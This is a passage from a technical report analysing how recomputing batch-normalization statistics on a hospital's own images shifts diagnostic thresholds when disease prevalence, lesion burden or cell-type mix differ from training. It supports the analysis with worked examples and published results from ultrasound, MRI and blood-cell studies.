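The errors fall on the majority group, which is healthy patients in screening and ill patients at the cancer centre. Vianna and colleagues saw the same pattern with ten classes. They recomputed a CIFAR-10 network's statistics on batches that held a single class, and accuracy on those batches fell from 95% to about 20%, although the images were uncorrupted. Accuracy fell less for classes missing from the batch, and it rose slightly for some of them.

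Vianna and colleagues explain this effect geometrically. Near its output, a network represents each image as a long list of activations, or a point in a space with many dimensions. They assume that the images of each class form a tight cluster in this space, and that the centres of the clusters lie in nearly perpendicular directions. The score for "horse" then measures how far a point extends in the horse direction. If the batch contains only horses, its mean is the centre of the horse cluster. Subtracting that mean lowers the score for "horse" but leaves the score for "cat" almost unchanged, because the cat direction is nearly perpendicular.

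Suppose, as an idealization, that the ten class centres have length 1 and are exactly perpendicular, and ignore the variance at first. Balanced training subtracts the average of all ten centres, so a typical horse scores 0.9 for "horse" and −0.1 for each of the other classes. With statistics from a batch of horses, the same horse scores 0 for every class. Only its deviation from the average horse then determines the prediction, and dividing by the batch's small standard deviation magnifies that deviation. A cat normalized with the horse statistics scores 1 for "cat", −1 for "horse" and 0 for the rest, so it is at least as easy to recognize as before. In general, a class with share $q$ of the batch loses $q-0.1$ from its score, so the most common class loses the most.

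The argument depends on both premises. For the tight clusters, Vianna and colleagues cite *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020), in which Papyan, Han and Donoho kept training networks that had stopped making errors on the training images. In the last layer, images of the same class drew together until they hardly varied. The researchers measured this on the training images of seven standard collections, each with equal numbers per class.

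Images from another hospital may form much less orderly clusters. In *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026) trained a network on breast pathology images from one hospital and applied it to others. The clusters drifted and partly merged while the decision boundary stayed fixed. At one of the new hospitals, 50.4% of the images showed tumour, but the network labeled only 15.0% as tumour. Recalibration did not cause this, because the network used group normalization, which computes its statistics from each image separately. Clusters may therefore be loosest at the hospitals with the most reason to recalibrate, and a mean computed there does not represent any one class.

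The premise of perpendicular centres fits ten classes better than two. Papyan and colleagues measured directions from the average of all the class centres, and found that the cosine of the angle between any two of $C$ classes approaches $-1/(C-1)$. That angle is 96° for ten classes, which is close to perpendicular, and 180° for two. Perpendicular centres produce exactly these angles once we subtract their average, so the two descriptions are compatible, and theory supports both. *The role of class encoding in neural collapse* (Massion, Makhlouf and Massart, 2026) shows for a simplified model that, before the average is subtracted, the centres can be perpendicular or spread at these wider angles, depending on how strongly training penalizes the final layer's offsets. *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (2025) derives perpendicular centres for a family of shallow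 networks.

When the diagnosis is either healthy or ill, the two class centres lie on opposite sides of their average, and any shift along the line between them affects both classes. As in the two-group example, a healthy majority moves towards the decision boundary and the ill minority moves away from it by the same amount. The more common class still fares worse, but the rare class benefits instead of staying where it was.

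### When the disease is a matter of degree

Many diseases have no clear gap between healthy and ill. For instance, pathologists grade fatty liver by how much fat they see. A network that learns ordered grades is unlikely to use a separate direction for each one. *Ordinal Neural Collapse as a Representation Prior for Visual Navigation* (2026) cites a proof that, in ordinal regression, the class means fall on a single line in order of rank. *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026) reports that when the target is a continuous quantity, the features keep its continuous structure.

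With a single feature, recalibration shifts all grades of disease in the same direction, and the patients nearest the threshold cross it first. Suppose the diseased half of the two-group training set is split equally between mild cases, $N(1,1)$, and severe cases, $N(3,1)$. The training mean is still 0, and with the threshold at 0 the network detects 84% of mild cases and 99.9% of severe ones. At a hospital with 90% prevalence and the same balance of mild and severe cases, the effective threshold rises to 1.6, and the network detects 27% of mild cases and 92% of severe ones. Most of the additional missed cases are therefore mild ones, for which early diagnosis may matter most.

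Severity can also move the threshold, even when prevalence is unchanged. If half of the recalibration batch is ill, as in training, but all the ill patients have severe disease, the batch mean is 0.5. A patient with mild disease who arrives later has a 69% chance of detection instead of 84%.

### When the error is small, large or hidden

Small changes in prevalence add few errors. If prevalence falls from 50% to 45% in the two-group example, errors rise from 23 to 26 per 1,000, and at 40% they reach 36. The increase grows roughly with the square of the change in prevalence. A new scanner can easily add more errors than that. With the stored statistics, an offset of 1 would produce 88 errors per 1,000 at 45% prevalence, so recalibration is clearly the better choice there. In the liver ultrasound collections, too, recalibration still worked under the actual difference in prevalence and had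 problems only at more extreme proportions.

Recentring on a finite batch also adds noise. Jhawar and Wang show that, even with balanced classes, recentring helps only if the scanner offset exceeds approximately the standard deviation of the activations divided by $\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of images in the batch. In the two-group example this minimum is 0.28 for a batch of 64, slightly more than the 0.2 by which a five-point fall in prevalence moves the decision threshold.

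Recalibration lowers specificity most when the network separates the classes moderately well. At 12.5% prevalence, specificity falls from 69% to 55% if the group means are one standard deviation apart, and from 98% to 69% if they are four apart, but it stays above 99% if they are twenty apart. A poor classifier has little specificity to lose, while a very good one has a wide empty gap between the classes in which the threshold can move. This gap no longer protects specificity when prevalence is extreme. At 1% prevalence, even the network with a separation of twenty has a specificity of only 58%. With a separation of one, the threshold moves little when it should move a lot. At 1% prevalence, recalibration puts it at −0.49, whereas the best threshold is 4.6, which is so high that the network would flag hardly anyone.

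An imbalanced training set can increase or reduce the specificity lost to recalibration. Suppose that 90% of the source images were diseased and training found the best threshold for that mixture, −0.55. Because this threshold is well below the source mean of 1.6, the ratio of standard deviations also affects how far it shifts. At a target with 50% prevalence, the effective threshold is −3.08, lower than most healthy images, and specificity is 14%. The stored statistics would have given 93%. For screening, a source with 10% prevalence is a better starting point than a balanced one. At a target with 1% prevalence, recalibration leaves a specificity of about 94%, compared with 52% from the balanced source. The stored statistics would still have done better, at 99.5%.

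A scanner's offset can cancel the change that prevalence makes in the batch mean. At 12.5% prevalence, the mix of patients lowers the mean by 1.5, and a scanner that adds 1.5 to every activation brings it back to 0. Recalibration therefore makes no correction to the mean. But healthy images now average −0.5 on the new scanner while the threshold is still 0, so specificity is 69%, the same as after recalibration without the offset. With this offset, the stored and recomputed statistics produce the same errors. Recalibration makes fewer total errors than keeping the stored statistics only if the scanner adds more than 1.5.

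The drop in variance from 5 to 2.75 would still be detectable, but a scanner with a gain of 1.35 and an offset of 2.02 would mask that as well. A hospital that compared the new statistics with the stored ones before deciding whether to recalibrate would then find them identical, even though its network flagged three in ten healthy people.

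## How lesion burden suppresses lesions or creates false ones

A segmentation network makes a separate decision at every voxel, so recalibration can shift its threshold even if the share of ill patients stays the same. Suppose half the patients at each of two liver clinics have a tumour, but a typical tumour covers 1% of the slice at one clinic and 20% at the other. The two clinics then produce different statistics. In the earlier formulas for a mixed batch, the share of affected positions, $f$, replaces prevalence. In the image itself, $f$ is the lesion burden averaged over the batch, including the healthy images. If 90% of the cancer centre's slices show a tumour and those tumours cover 22% of the slice on average, $f$ is about 20%, compared with zero for the screening programme's 200 mammograms.

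Cropping also changes $f$. Trimming a 512 × 512 slice to its central 362 × 362 pixels removes half the area, so a lesion in the middle takes up twice as large a share of the image.

When normalization statistics are recomputed, a change at some positions affects the normalized values at all the others. Burns and Steinhardt showed this by painting a black border around test photographs, leaving only the central quarter of the area visible. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 65.0% with stored statistics and 52.5% with recomputed ones; on TinyImageNet, it was 22.6% and 11.8%. The activations in the centre were usable as they were, but recomputation rescaled them to compensate for the border. Few lesions cover three quarters of an image, so their effect is usually smaller.

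### Why the affected share differs between layers

The receptive field of an activation is the patch of the image that can influence it. In *A Field of Experts Prior for Adapting Neural Networks at Test Time*, Karani, Brunner and colleagues (2022) treat each activation in an MRI network as a one-number summary of its patch. A lesion can change every activation whose patch overlaps it, and because patches grow with depth, it can change a larger share of the activations in deeper layers.

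For example, a square lesion 20 pixels wide covers 0.15% of a 512 × 512 image. In a layer with 3 × 3 receptive fields, it touches 22 × 22 positions, or 0.18%. With receptive fields 101 pixels wide, it touches 120 × 120 positions, or 5.5%.

Most networks also shrink the grid as they go deeper. Suppose a network merges each block of 16 × 16 pixels into one position, and a 4 × 4 lesion inside one block raises the pixels it covers by 5. Taking the block's maximum keeps the signal strong and increases the affected share of the grid sixteenfold, from 0.006% to 0.1%. Taking the average leaves a rise of only 0.31, which ordinary variation in anatomy may hide. The $f$ in the following examples therefore describes one channel and may differ greatly from the lesion burden a radiologist would measure.

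### The threshold at different lesion burdens

In an example channel, background voxels follow $N(0,1)$ and lesion voxels follow $N(5,1)$. At the source, 2% of voxels belong to lesions, and the network marks a voxel as lesion if its normalized activation exceeds 2. The source mean is 0.1 and the variance is $1+0.02\times0.98\times25=1.49$, so the cut-off corresponds to a raw activation of $0.1+2\times1.22=2.54$. The table shows the effect of recalibrating the network at other lesion fractions $f$, with all figures calculated from this example.

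| Lesion share of batch | Mean | Standard deviation | Effective threshold | Lesion voxels found | Background voxels flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 99.9% (in later patients) | 2.3% |
| 2% (source) | 0.10 | 1.22 | 2.54 | 99.3% | 0.55% |
| 5% | 0.25 | 1.48 | 3.21 | 96% | 0.07% |
| 10% | 0.50 | 1.80 | 4.11 | 81% | 0.002% |
| 20% | 1.00 | 2.24 | 5.47 | 32% | almost none |

At the cancer centre, where $f$ is 20%, recalibration makes the network miss two thirds of the tumour tissue, and its Dice score is 0.48 instead of the 0.99 it would be with the stored statistics. In the screening programme, recalibration increases the number of falsely marked pixels on a lesion-free 512 × 512 image from about 1,450 to about 5,960.

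Most of the shift comes from the variance. When lesion burden rises from 2% to 20%, the threshold rises by 2.93, with 0.90 due to the higher mean and 2.03 to the larger standard deviation. Updating only the mean would leave 94% of lesion voxels above the threshold, while updating only the variance would leave 67%. In the two-group example, the variance had no effect on the threshold because the threshold was at the training mean. But lesions are usually a small part of an image, so a network needs a threshold well above the mean to find them. Any change in the standard deviation is then multiplied by the number of standard deviations between the mean and the threshold.

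Faint lesions disappear first. Suppose a patient at the cancer centre has a second, smaller tumour whose voxels average 4 instead of 5. The source threshold would catch 93% of those voxels, but the recalibrated one would catch only 7%. The small tumour's own activations are unchanged, but most of it is missed because the large tumours in the batch shifted the normalization statistics.

A detection network may tolerate more missed voxels than a segmentation network because it only has to report that a lesion is present. If one marked voxel is enough to raise an alert, a tumour of 100 voxels will almost certainly raise one even when the network finds only 32% of its voxels. A lesion of three voxels will raise one about 68% of the time, if the voxels vary independently. But under this rule, any of the thousands of falsely marked pixels in a healthy image would also raise an alert.

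### Channels that respond almost only to lesions

A channel that separates lesion from background more cleanly is still prone to these errors. If the means stay at 0 and 5 but both standard deviations fall to 0.1, the variance at the source is $0.01+0.49=0.50$, and 98% of it comes from the difference between lesion and background. The overall standard deviation is 0.71, seven times that of the background alone.

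In a lesion-free batch, the standard deviation falls to 0.1. Recalibration divides by this smaller number, which amplifies the background noise about sevenfold. The effective threshold drops from 1.51, which background voxels practically never reach, to 0.2, which 2.3% of them exceed. A lesion voxel in a later patient now has a normalized value of 50 instead of 6.9, far outside the range the following layers were trained on. The constant $\varepsilon$ in the normalization formula limits such amplification, but a common setting of 0.00001 is a thousandth of the background variance here, too small to make a practical difference. A hospital would cause this problem if it recalibrated only on healthy scans in the hope of getting a clean reference.

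High lesion burden harms the clean channel too. At $f=20\%$, the effective threshold is 5.005, and the network finds only 48% of lesion voxels, although lesion and background are fifty standard deviations apart. The reason is a limit that applies to every channel. The average lesion voxel lies $(1-f)D$ above the batch mean, and the standard deviation is at least $\sqrt{f(1-f)}\,D$, so its normalized value cannot exceed

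$$\frac{(1-f)D}{\sqrt{f(1-f)}\,D}=\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}.$$

This limit falls from 7 at a lesion share of 2% to 2 at 20% and 1 at 50%. A bigger difference between lesion and background does not raise it, because the standard deviation increases by the same factor.

### When a lesion changes its own statistics

In the channel with standard deviations of 1, the emergency department's one small tumour among 64 X-rays raises the batch's standard deviation by only 0.2%, so recalibration does not suppress the tumour. Because the batch contains so little disease, the threshold falls to about 2.00, which causes more false positives in the other 63 images.

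A large lesion in a small batch can suppress itself. Suppose a tumour fills 40% of a cropped liver slice, and the network recomputes its statistics for each batch at prediction time:

| Batch | Lesion share | Effective threshold | Tumour voxels found |
|---|---|---|---|
| This slice alone | 40% | 7.29 | 1% |
| With 3 healthy slices | 10% | 4.11 | 81% |
| With 63 healthy slices | 0.6% | 2.18 | 99.8% |

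Self-suppression can occur even when the hospital's average lesion burden matches the source. If one slice in twenty contains such a tumour, the average burden is 2%, as in training. About 81% of random batches of four contain no tumour, and their threshold is too low. The threshold is too high in every batch that does contain a tumour, so the error is systematic for ill patients.

Freezing statistics from a pool of images largely avoids self-suppression, but the lesion share of a small pool still varies by chance. With 64 randomly chosen slices, it typically varies by about 1.1 percentage points around 2%, even though the pool contains millions of voxels. Voxels from the same tumour are not independent observations, nor are neighbouring slices from the same patient, so the number of patients matters more than the number of voxels. As with prevalence, adding patients reduces this noise but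 not the bias.

Other kinds of adaptation also pose a risk to small predicted lesions. *HD-TTA* (Jhawar and Wang, 2026) proposes a method for brain tumours that handles any prediction below 300 voxels separately, because further adjustment might make the tumour vanish. The paper also suggests that methods which reward confident predictions perform poorly because background voxels so heavily outnumber tumour voxels. Neither problem arises from batch statistics, so a hospital that combines recalibration with further adaptation could face both in addition to any problems caused by recalibration.

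### How later layers undo or compound the error

A real network has many normalization layers, and recalibration changes all of them. If an early layer shifts a channel by a constant, the next convolution's output also shifts by a constant, and the next recalibrated layer removes that shift. Errors in the mean alone therefore do not build up through linear layers.

Differences in gain between channels persist. At the cancer centre, the standard deviation of the lesion channel rises from 1.22 to 2.24, while that of a channel unaffected by lesions stays the same. When the next convolution adds the two channels, the lesion channel contributes about 45% less than it did in training, and rescaling the sum cannot restore the original proportions.

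Most networks also contain rectifiers, which set negative values to zero. Suppose the learned shift $\beta$ is −2 and the scale $\gamma$ is 1, so that the rectifier passes only normalized activations above 2. After recalibration at $f=20\%$, the rectifier sets 68% of lesion voxels to zero, the same value as most of the background. Later layers cannot recover the original activations from these zeros, although they may infer the missing tissue from neighbouring voxels or other channels.

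Spatial context can remove false lesions but make suppression worse. For example, a later layer might mark a voxel only if at least five of the nine voxels in its 3 × 3 neighbourhood passed the cut-off. If voxels vary independently, this rule reduces the false-positive rate in the lesion-free batch from 2.3% to less than one in a million, but it also reduces the share of voxels found inside a tumour at the cancer centre from 32% to 12%. Noise in real scans is correlated between neighbouring voxels, so the rule would remove fewer false positives than this calculation implies.

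Training also gives networks some tolerance to changes in lesion burden. Lesion burden varied by chance between training batches, and each batch was normalized with its own statistics, so the filters had to work across that range. A network trained on batches with 0% to 5% lesion voxels may well cope with a hospital at 4%, but it has had no comparable preparation for a steady 20%.

### Swelling, necrosis and diffuse disease

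Tumours rarely look uniform. A brain tumour may have a dead (necrotic) core and a margin of swollen tissue, which can take up far more space than the tumour. If a spherical tumour 3 cm across has 1.5 cm of swelling on every side, the two together occupy eight times the volume of the tumour alone. In a channel that responds to both, $f$ is eight times what the tumour's size would suggest.

The parts of a tumour can also offset each other in the mean. Suppose swelling averages 5, necrosis averages −5, and the two are equally common. The mean then stays at 0 whatever the lesion burden. But if each part grows from 1% to 10% of voxels, the variance rises from 1.5 to 6 and the effective threshold from 2.45 to 4.90, so the network detects 54% of the swollen voxels instead of 99.5%.

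Diffuse disease is harder still, because it can change every voxel of an organ. Fat brightens the liver on ultrasound, much as a higher brightness setting does. Suppose a channel covers only liver tissue and its activation rises by 1 for every 10 percentage points of fat. If average liver fat is 10% at the source and 25% at an obesity clinic, with the same spread, recalibration subtracts the extra 1.5. A clinic patient with 25% fat then receives the same normalized value as a source patient with 10%. Fibrosis, or scarring, can resemble a change of gain. If it doubles the strength of a texture pattern throughout every patient's liver, the standard deviation doubles too, and dividing by this larger value during recalibration removes the difference.

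The healthy tissue around a focal tumour gives some indication of how the scanner has affected image intensities. *Nonparametric Density Flows for MRI Intensity Normalisation* (2018) describes the lack of such a reference as a basic limitation of every method that matches intensity histograms. It is unclear how to proceed when the distributions really do differ. The paper's examples are varying amounts of fluid and fat in brain and whole-body scans.

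Some diffuse diseases leave enough tissue unaffected to serve as a brightness reference. For amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease of the nerve cells that control movement, *Voxel-Based MRI Intensitometry Reveals Extent of Cerebral White Matter Pathology* excluded the nerve tracts that earlier research had linked to it and set each scan's brightness using the remaining white matter. A fatty liver may contain no unaffected liver tissue, in which case the reference would have to come from another organ in the image, such as the kidney.

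### Evidence from the normalization of brain scans

Researchers faced the same problem before deep networks became common. Shinohara, Sweeney and colleagues (2014) explain in *Statistical normalization techniques for magnetic resonance imaging* that MRI intensities have arbitrary units that differ between visits and patients. Most analyses therefore begin by rescaling each scan. Z-scoring, one way to do this, subtracts the scan's mean and divides by its standard deviation. This is the same calculation as recalibration, applied to raw intensities with a batch of one.

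Several normalization methods for multiple sclerosis are designed to limit the influence of lesions. Roy, Carass and colleagues (2013) designed the method in *Longitudinal Intensity Normalization in the Presence of Multiple Sclerosis Lesions* to give stable segmentations across repeated scans. *Longitudinal Intensity Normalization in Multiple Sclerosis Patients* estimates tissue intensities with a statistical model intended to be unaffected by lesions. A later review, *Harmonization Strategies in Multicenter MRI-Based Radiomics*, lists seven principles for normalizing images, including that biological abnormalities should not affect the result and that information about disease should not be lost.

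Kuijf, Jansen and colleagues (2017), in *Brain MR image intensity normalization in the presence of pathology*, compared six normalization methods on 25 people scanned twice, five years apart. The participants had white matter hyperintensities, which are small areas of damage common in older brains, and infarcts, where tissue has died from lack of blood. Between the scans, the average volume of hyperintensities went from 6.8 to 6.9 ml, and the average volume of infarcts rose from 9.9 to 18.7 ml. A good method should give the same tissue the same intensity in both scans, so the researchers compared intensities at voxels whose tissue type had not changed. All six methods reduced the difference between scans. Z-scoring and division by the standard deviation alone performed worst, which the researchers attributed to the lesions. One of the three best methods sets the scale from a large uniform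 region, usually the healthy white matter.

The ranking is useful, but the explanation for it is less certain. Each scan covers about eight litres, based on its published dimensions, so hyperintensities and infarcts together made up roughly 0.2% of it at first and 0.3% five years later. If the statistics covered the whole scan, even lesions five standard deviations from the background would have increased the standard deviation by little more than 1% between visits. Lesions would have a larger effect if the statistics covered only brain tissue or if a participant had large infarcts. Other anatomical changes may also have contributed, since the amount of fluid inside the skull varies with age. The study had no lesion-free group to separate these causes.

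Reiche, Moody and Khademi (2019) report in *Pathology-preserving intensity standardization framework for multiinstitutional FLAIR MRI datasets* that three common intensity standardization methods often blended lesions into the surrounding tissue on FLAIR scans, a type of MRI on which white matter damage appears bright. One matches each scan's mean and standard deviation to those of a reference. Their own method subtracts the lowest intensity, then scales the scan so that the peak of its histogram, which represents normal brain tissue, is at a fixed value. A moderate number of bright lesion voxels does not move that peak.

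Reiche and colleagues measured contrast as the difference between lesion and surrounding intensity divided by their sum. It rose slightly on average, from 0.335 to 0.339. This is weak evidence that lesions are protected, because multiplying a scan by a constant cannot change that ratio and subtracting a constant raises it automatically. They left the effect of lesion load to future work.

Karani and colleagues trained a network to outline white matter hyperintensities on scans from Utrecht and tested it on scans from Singapore. For each new patient, one of the methods they tested adjusted a small module at the network's input until the mean and variance of every later channel resembled those of the training patients. Recalibration replaces the statistics directly, but both approaches work to remove the effect of a patient's unusual lesion burden. The method lowered the average Dice score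 from 0.37 to 0.24. Across eleven test sets of healthy anatomy, including the prostate, heart and spinal cord, it raised the score on eight and lowered it by at most 0.05 on the others.

We would expect that contrast if lesion burden caused the damage, since the size of a heart or prostate varies much less between patients than the volume of lesions. The contrast does not prove this, because Karani and colleagues did not report the lesion burden at each hospital. Another result also supports this explanation. They observed that last-layer features formed two groups, one for the background and a much smaller one for the region of interest. When they also compared patches that the network had confidently labeled as lesion, the Dice score rose to 0.42. A network fine-tuned on labeled scans from Singapore reached 0.77, so most of the gap remained.

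Matching statistics does not always harm lesion segmentation. In *HD-TTA*, a network trained on adult brain tumours was already fairly accurate on children's tumours, and a method that aligns feature statistics raised its Dice score from 87.0% to 87.4%. That network uses instance normalization, which computes statistics from each scan separately during and after training, so its filters had always worked with statistics that included the patient's own tumour.

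## What experiments on medical images show

Measuring how much harm case mix does on its own requires changing the patients in the recalibration batch while keeping the scanner the same. Vianna and colleagues did this with liver ultrasound in a short test in their paper's appendix. In their main ultrasound experiments, they moved the task to a second hospital, where the scanner was different too.

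### Changing only the patients

Vianna and colleagues trained an 18-layer network to tell fatty from non-fatty livers on the transplant centre's 7,529 images, using biopsies as the reference. For the appendix test, they made batches of images from the same hospital with four different proportions of fatty livers and compared the stored statistics with those recomputed from each batch.

| Fatty livers in the batch | Accuracy, stored statistics | Accuracy, recomputed statistics | Accuracy predicted by a one-channel model |
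|---|---|---|---|
| 84% (as in training) | 82.3% | 83.1% | 86% |
| 100% | 92.2% | 84.4% | 85% |
| 50% | 71.9% | 67.2% | 63% |
| 0% | 51.6% | 21.9% | 15% |

Recomputing the statistics did no harm when the proportions of fatty and healthy livers matched those in training. Performance fell by 4.7 points when half the livers were fatty, 7.8 points when all were fatty and 29.7 points when all were healthy. The all-healthy ultrasound batch is the furthest from the training mix, and it corresponds to the breast-screening programme's 200 cancer-free mammograms.

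The last column contains predictions calculated for this report, not results from the study. With stored statistics, the network correctly classified 92.2% of fatty livers and 51.6% of healthy ones. Two bell curves of equal spread reproduce those rates if their centres are 1.46 standard deviations apart and the threshold is almost exactly at the centre of the healthy group. The predictions come from putting this threshold into the effective-threshold formula. They are surprisingly close to the measured results for a model with one channel and one normalization step, although they exaggerate the losses at 50% and 0%.

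When a batch contains only one class, we can use the accuracy to calculate the share of images that the network flagged as fatty. With stored statistics, the network flagged 92.2% of the all-fatty batch and 48.4% of the all-healthy batch. With recomputed statistics, it flagged 84.4% and 78.1%. These last two shares are both near the training prevalence of 84%, as we would expect from the two-group example.

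The test was probably small, since all six percentages for the altered proportions match multiples of 1/64, which suggests that each comes from 64 images. If so, the loss at 50% is three images and the loss in the all-fatty batch is five, and chance could easily produce either. The loss in the all-healthy batch would be 19 images, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

### Changing the hospital as well

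The second hospital's 55 patients supplied 550 images. Vianna and colleagues tested these in their natural mix and also resampled them to make balanced, all-healthy and all-fatty batches. In addition to full recalibration, they tested a selective method that keeps the stored statistics in the channels most sensitive to class. (The table adds the published gains and losses to the accuracy with stored statistics.)

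| Target batch | Stored statistics | Recalibrated | Selective method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69% fatty (natural mix) | 76.5% | 82.1% | 77.4% |
| 50% fatty | 65.8% | 72.2% | 74.0% |
| All healthy | 34.6% | 22.7% | 63.6% |
| All fatty | 96.6% | 72.6% | 75.2% |

At the hospital's natural mix, recalibration added 5.6 points. At 50%, it added 6.4 points, although the same proportion had led to a 4.7-point loss when the scanner stayed the same. The benefit of correcting for the new hospital's images evidently outweighed the error from the change in prevalence. Both gains are imprecise, with a published uncertainty of four to five points either way. If each patient contributed ten images, the healthy images came from only 17 people.

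When every image in the batch came from one class, recalibration lowered accuracy by 11.9 points on healthy livers and 24.0 points on fatty ones. The recalibrated model flagged 77.3% of images as diseased in the all-healthy batch, slightly more than the 72.6% it flagged in the all-fatty batch. With the stored statistics, the model wrongly flagged 65.4% of healthy livers, but it flagged a larger share of fatty ones (96.6%).

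The selective method raised accuracy by 29.0 points on healthy livers but lowered it by 21.4 points on fatty ones, so it mostly traded one kind of error for the other. Averaged over the two single-class batches, accuracy was 65.6% with stored statistics, 69.4% with the selective method and 47.7% with full recalibration, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. A hospital that mainly sees fatty livers would have done better to keep the stored statistics.

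### Adding noise to the images

Vianna and colleagues also added speckle, the grainy interference typical of ultrasound, to the second hospital's images at four strengths. This increased the acquisition shift without changing the patients.

| Target batch | Stored, no added noise | Recalibrated, no added noise | Stored, heaviest noise | Recalibrated, heaviest noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69% fatty | 76.5% | 82.1% | 60.4% | 65.4% |
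| 50% fatty | 65.8% | 72.2% | 48.0% | 59.9% |
| All healthy | 34.6% | 22.7% | 15.9% | 25.8% |
| All fatty | 96.6% | 72.6% | 79.9% | 74.1% |

Adding noise made recalibration look better relative to stored statistics, but only because the network with stored statistics got worse. On all-healthy batches, recalibration's loss of 11.9 points became a gain of 3.4 under the lightest noise and 9.9 under the heaviest. On all-fatty batches, its loss shrank from 24.0 points to 5.8. The recalibrated network's own accuracy barely changed. Across all noise levels, it stayed between 72.2% and 74.2% on fatty livers and between 22.7% and 27.0% on healthy ones, so the network still misclassified about three healthy livers in four.

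This roughly matches the algebra for a uniform gain and offset, in which the error from case mix does not depend on the size of the scanner's effect. Speckle is not a uniform gain and offset, so the agreement could have been much worse. In the mixed batches, however, recalibrated accuracy fell as the noise increased, because noise makes the two classes harder to tell apart at any threshold.

By contrast, the selective method correctly classified 89.9% of fatty livers but only 21.3% of healthy ones at the heaviest noise, so the large gain for healthy patients had mostly disappeared.

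Four proportions are too few to locate the point where recalibration stops being worthwhile. The same paper's experiments on CIFAR-10 photographs, with batches of 500 images, include intermediate levels of imbalance. On clean images, recalibration lost 1.6 points when all ten classes were present, 15.2 with five classes, 32.4 with three and 75.1 with one. On the most heavily corrupted images, it gained 25.2 points with ten classes and 9.0 with five, but lost 3.5 with three and 42.2 with one, so the break-even point was between three and five classes. There is no reason to expect the same figure for a diagnosis with two classes, but a larger acquisition shift probably still lets recalibration tolerate more imbalance before it does net harm.

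### What accuracy leaves out

Vianna and colleagues report only accuracy, which is hard to interpret here because it depends on prevalence even when the network's behaviour does not. In the same-hospital test, labelling every liver fatty would have given 84% accuracy at the training proportions. The network scored 82.3% with stored statistics and 83.1% with recomputed ones.

LAME (introduced in 2022), another method in the comparison, classified almost every liver at the second hospital as fatty. It leaves the network's parameters unchanged and adjusts only the outputs, partly by making similar images receive similar predictions. It scored 68.7% at the natural mix, 50.0% on the balanced batch, 0.6% on healthy livers and 100% on fatty ones. Someone who saw only the first figure might think it a somewhat weak classifier. The result also suggests that leaving the batch statistics alone is not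 enough to make an adaptation method safe when prevalence changes.

We also cannot determine from accuracy at one cut-off whether the network still ranked fatty livers above healthy ones, and so whether a new threshold would recover much of the loss. Pathologists graded the fat in each biopsy, but the network only classified livers as fatty or not, and the study does not break down its results by grade. So we don't know whether the network missed mild cases first in these patients, as the earlier calculations predict.

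### Blood cells and frozen foundation models

Many recent systems use a foundation model, a large network trained once on a broad collection of images, without retraining it. A laboratory can run its own images through the model, keep the list of numbers (features) it produces for each image, and train only a small classifier on those features. Sharma and Tapadiva (2026), in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, tested 15 models this way on images of white blood cells.

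The classifiers learned to recognize five cell types from a collection of 10,298 images. Macro-F1, the performance measure, averages the F1 scores of the five types, so a rare type counts as much as a common one. Each F1 score combines sensitivity with precision, the share of cells given a label that belong to that type. The classifiers scored between 0.98 and 0.997 on held-out images from the source collection. On three other collections, from different instruments and laboratories, macro-F1 fell by between 34% and 72%.

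To correct for the new instruments, Sharma and Tapadiva standardized each feature by subtracting its mean over the target batch and dividing by its standard deviation. Recalibration does the same calculation at every normalization layer, but here it happens only once, after the frozen network has run. Its effects therefore cannot compound through later layers, but it also cannot undo the new instrument's effects on earlier layers. The method also works with vision transformers, which normally have no batch normalization and make up most of the 15 models.

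For the problem of case mix, the shared arithmetic matters more than where in the network it is applied. As in the two-group example, the means depend on the class proportions, which here are the proportions of cell types. Classes tend to be furthest apart in the features at the end of a network, so a change in proportions shifts the means of those features a long way. The study is good evidence about the mechanism, but its numbers do not carry over directly to recalibrated layers.

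Sharma and Tapadiva resampled each of the three target collections to six mixtures of cell types, which gave 18 scenarios, and standardized batches of 400 cells. Standardization lowered macro-F1 by 0.07 on a mixture roughly like a healthy adult's blood (62% neutrophils, 30% lymphocytes and 8% from the other three types), and by 0.08 on one with 80% neutrophils, which might occur during an infection. On the other four mixtures, which included an even split, it raised macro-F1 by nearly 0.09 on average (calculated from the published means). The average gain overall was 0.032. A laboratory that tested the method only on balanced data would have adopted it and then got worse results on ordinary blood.

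Sharma and Tapadiva's alternative, Class-Balanced Re-standardization (CBR), gives each cell type equal weight in the mean, using the classifier's own predictions in place of labels. It raised macro-F1 in all 18 scenarios, by 0.007 to 0.109 and by 0.059 on average. Balancing only the mean raised it by 0.053 on average, so the mean accounts for most of the gain. The average gain was 0.098 with the true labels, so errors in the predictions reduced the gain.

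"All 18 scenarios" refers to averages over the 15 models. CBR lowered the score in 29 of the 270 combinations of model and scenario, 23 of them in the two most skewed mixtures, while plain standardization lowered it in 96. But in a mixture with 2% lymphocytes and 40% neutrophils, plain standardization improved the score more than CBR at every batch size tested.

### Batch size and label-shift correction in the blood-cell study

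Sharma and Tapadiva also varied the batch size, which lets us check the earlier argument that more images reduce noise but not bias. The table shows the change in macro-F1 for the two mixtures with the most neutrophils.

| Cells in the batch | 62% neutrophils, plain | 62% neutrophils, CBR | 80% neutrophils, plain | 80% neutrophils, CBR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | −0.003 | +0.024 | −0.011 | +0.072 |
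| 32 | −0.017 | +0.040 | −0.027 | +0.069 |
| 64 | −0.057 | +0.015 | −0.065 | +0.059 |
| 128 | −0.062 | +0.020 | −0.078 | +0.057 |

Plain standardization did more harm in larger batches. The scoring may explain part of this, because a batch of 16 cells from healthy blood contains a basophil, the rarest type, only about one time in seven, so small batches seldom test performance on the rare types. Still, these results don't support the idea that a hospital can fix the problem by collecting more images with the same case mix.

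CBR was unreliable in very small batches. With 16 cells from the healthy-adult mixture, it raised the score on average but lowered it in 46.5% of draws. Sharma and Tapadiva recommend batches of at least 32 cells.

They also tried black box shift estimation (BBSE), which treats the whole problem as label shift. It infers the target's class proportions from the classifier's predictions and its known error rates on source images, then adjusts the output probabilities to match. BBSE lowered macro-F1 in all 18 scenarios, by 0.035 on average. A similar adjustment had raised accuracy in *Adaptive Test-Time Personalization for Federated Learning*, but on clean images, where each class looked the same as in training. That is not true of images from the new microscopes. The two results also use different measures, and an adjustment that favours common types can raise accuracy while lowering macro-F1.

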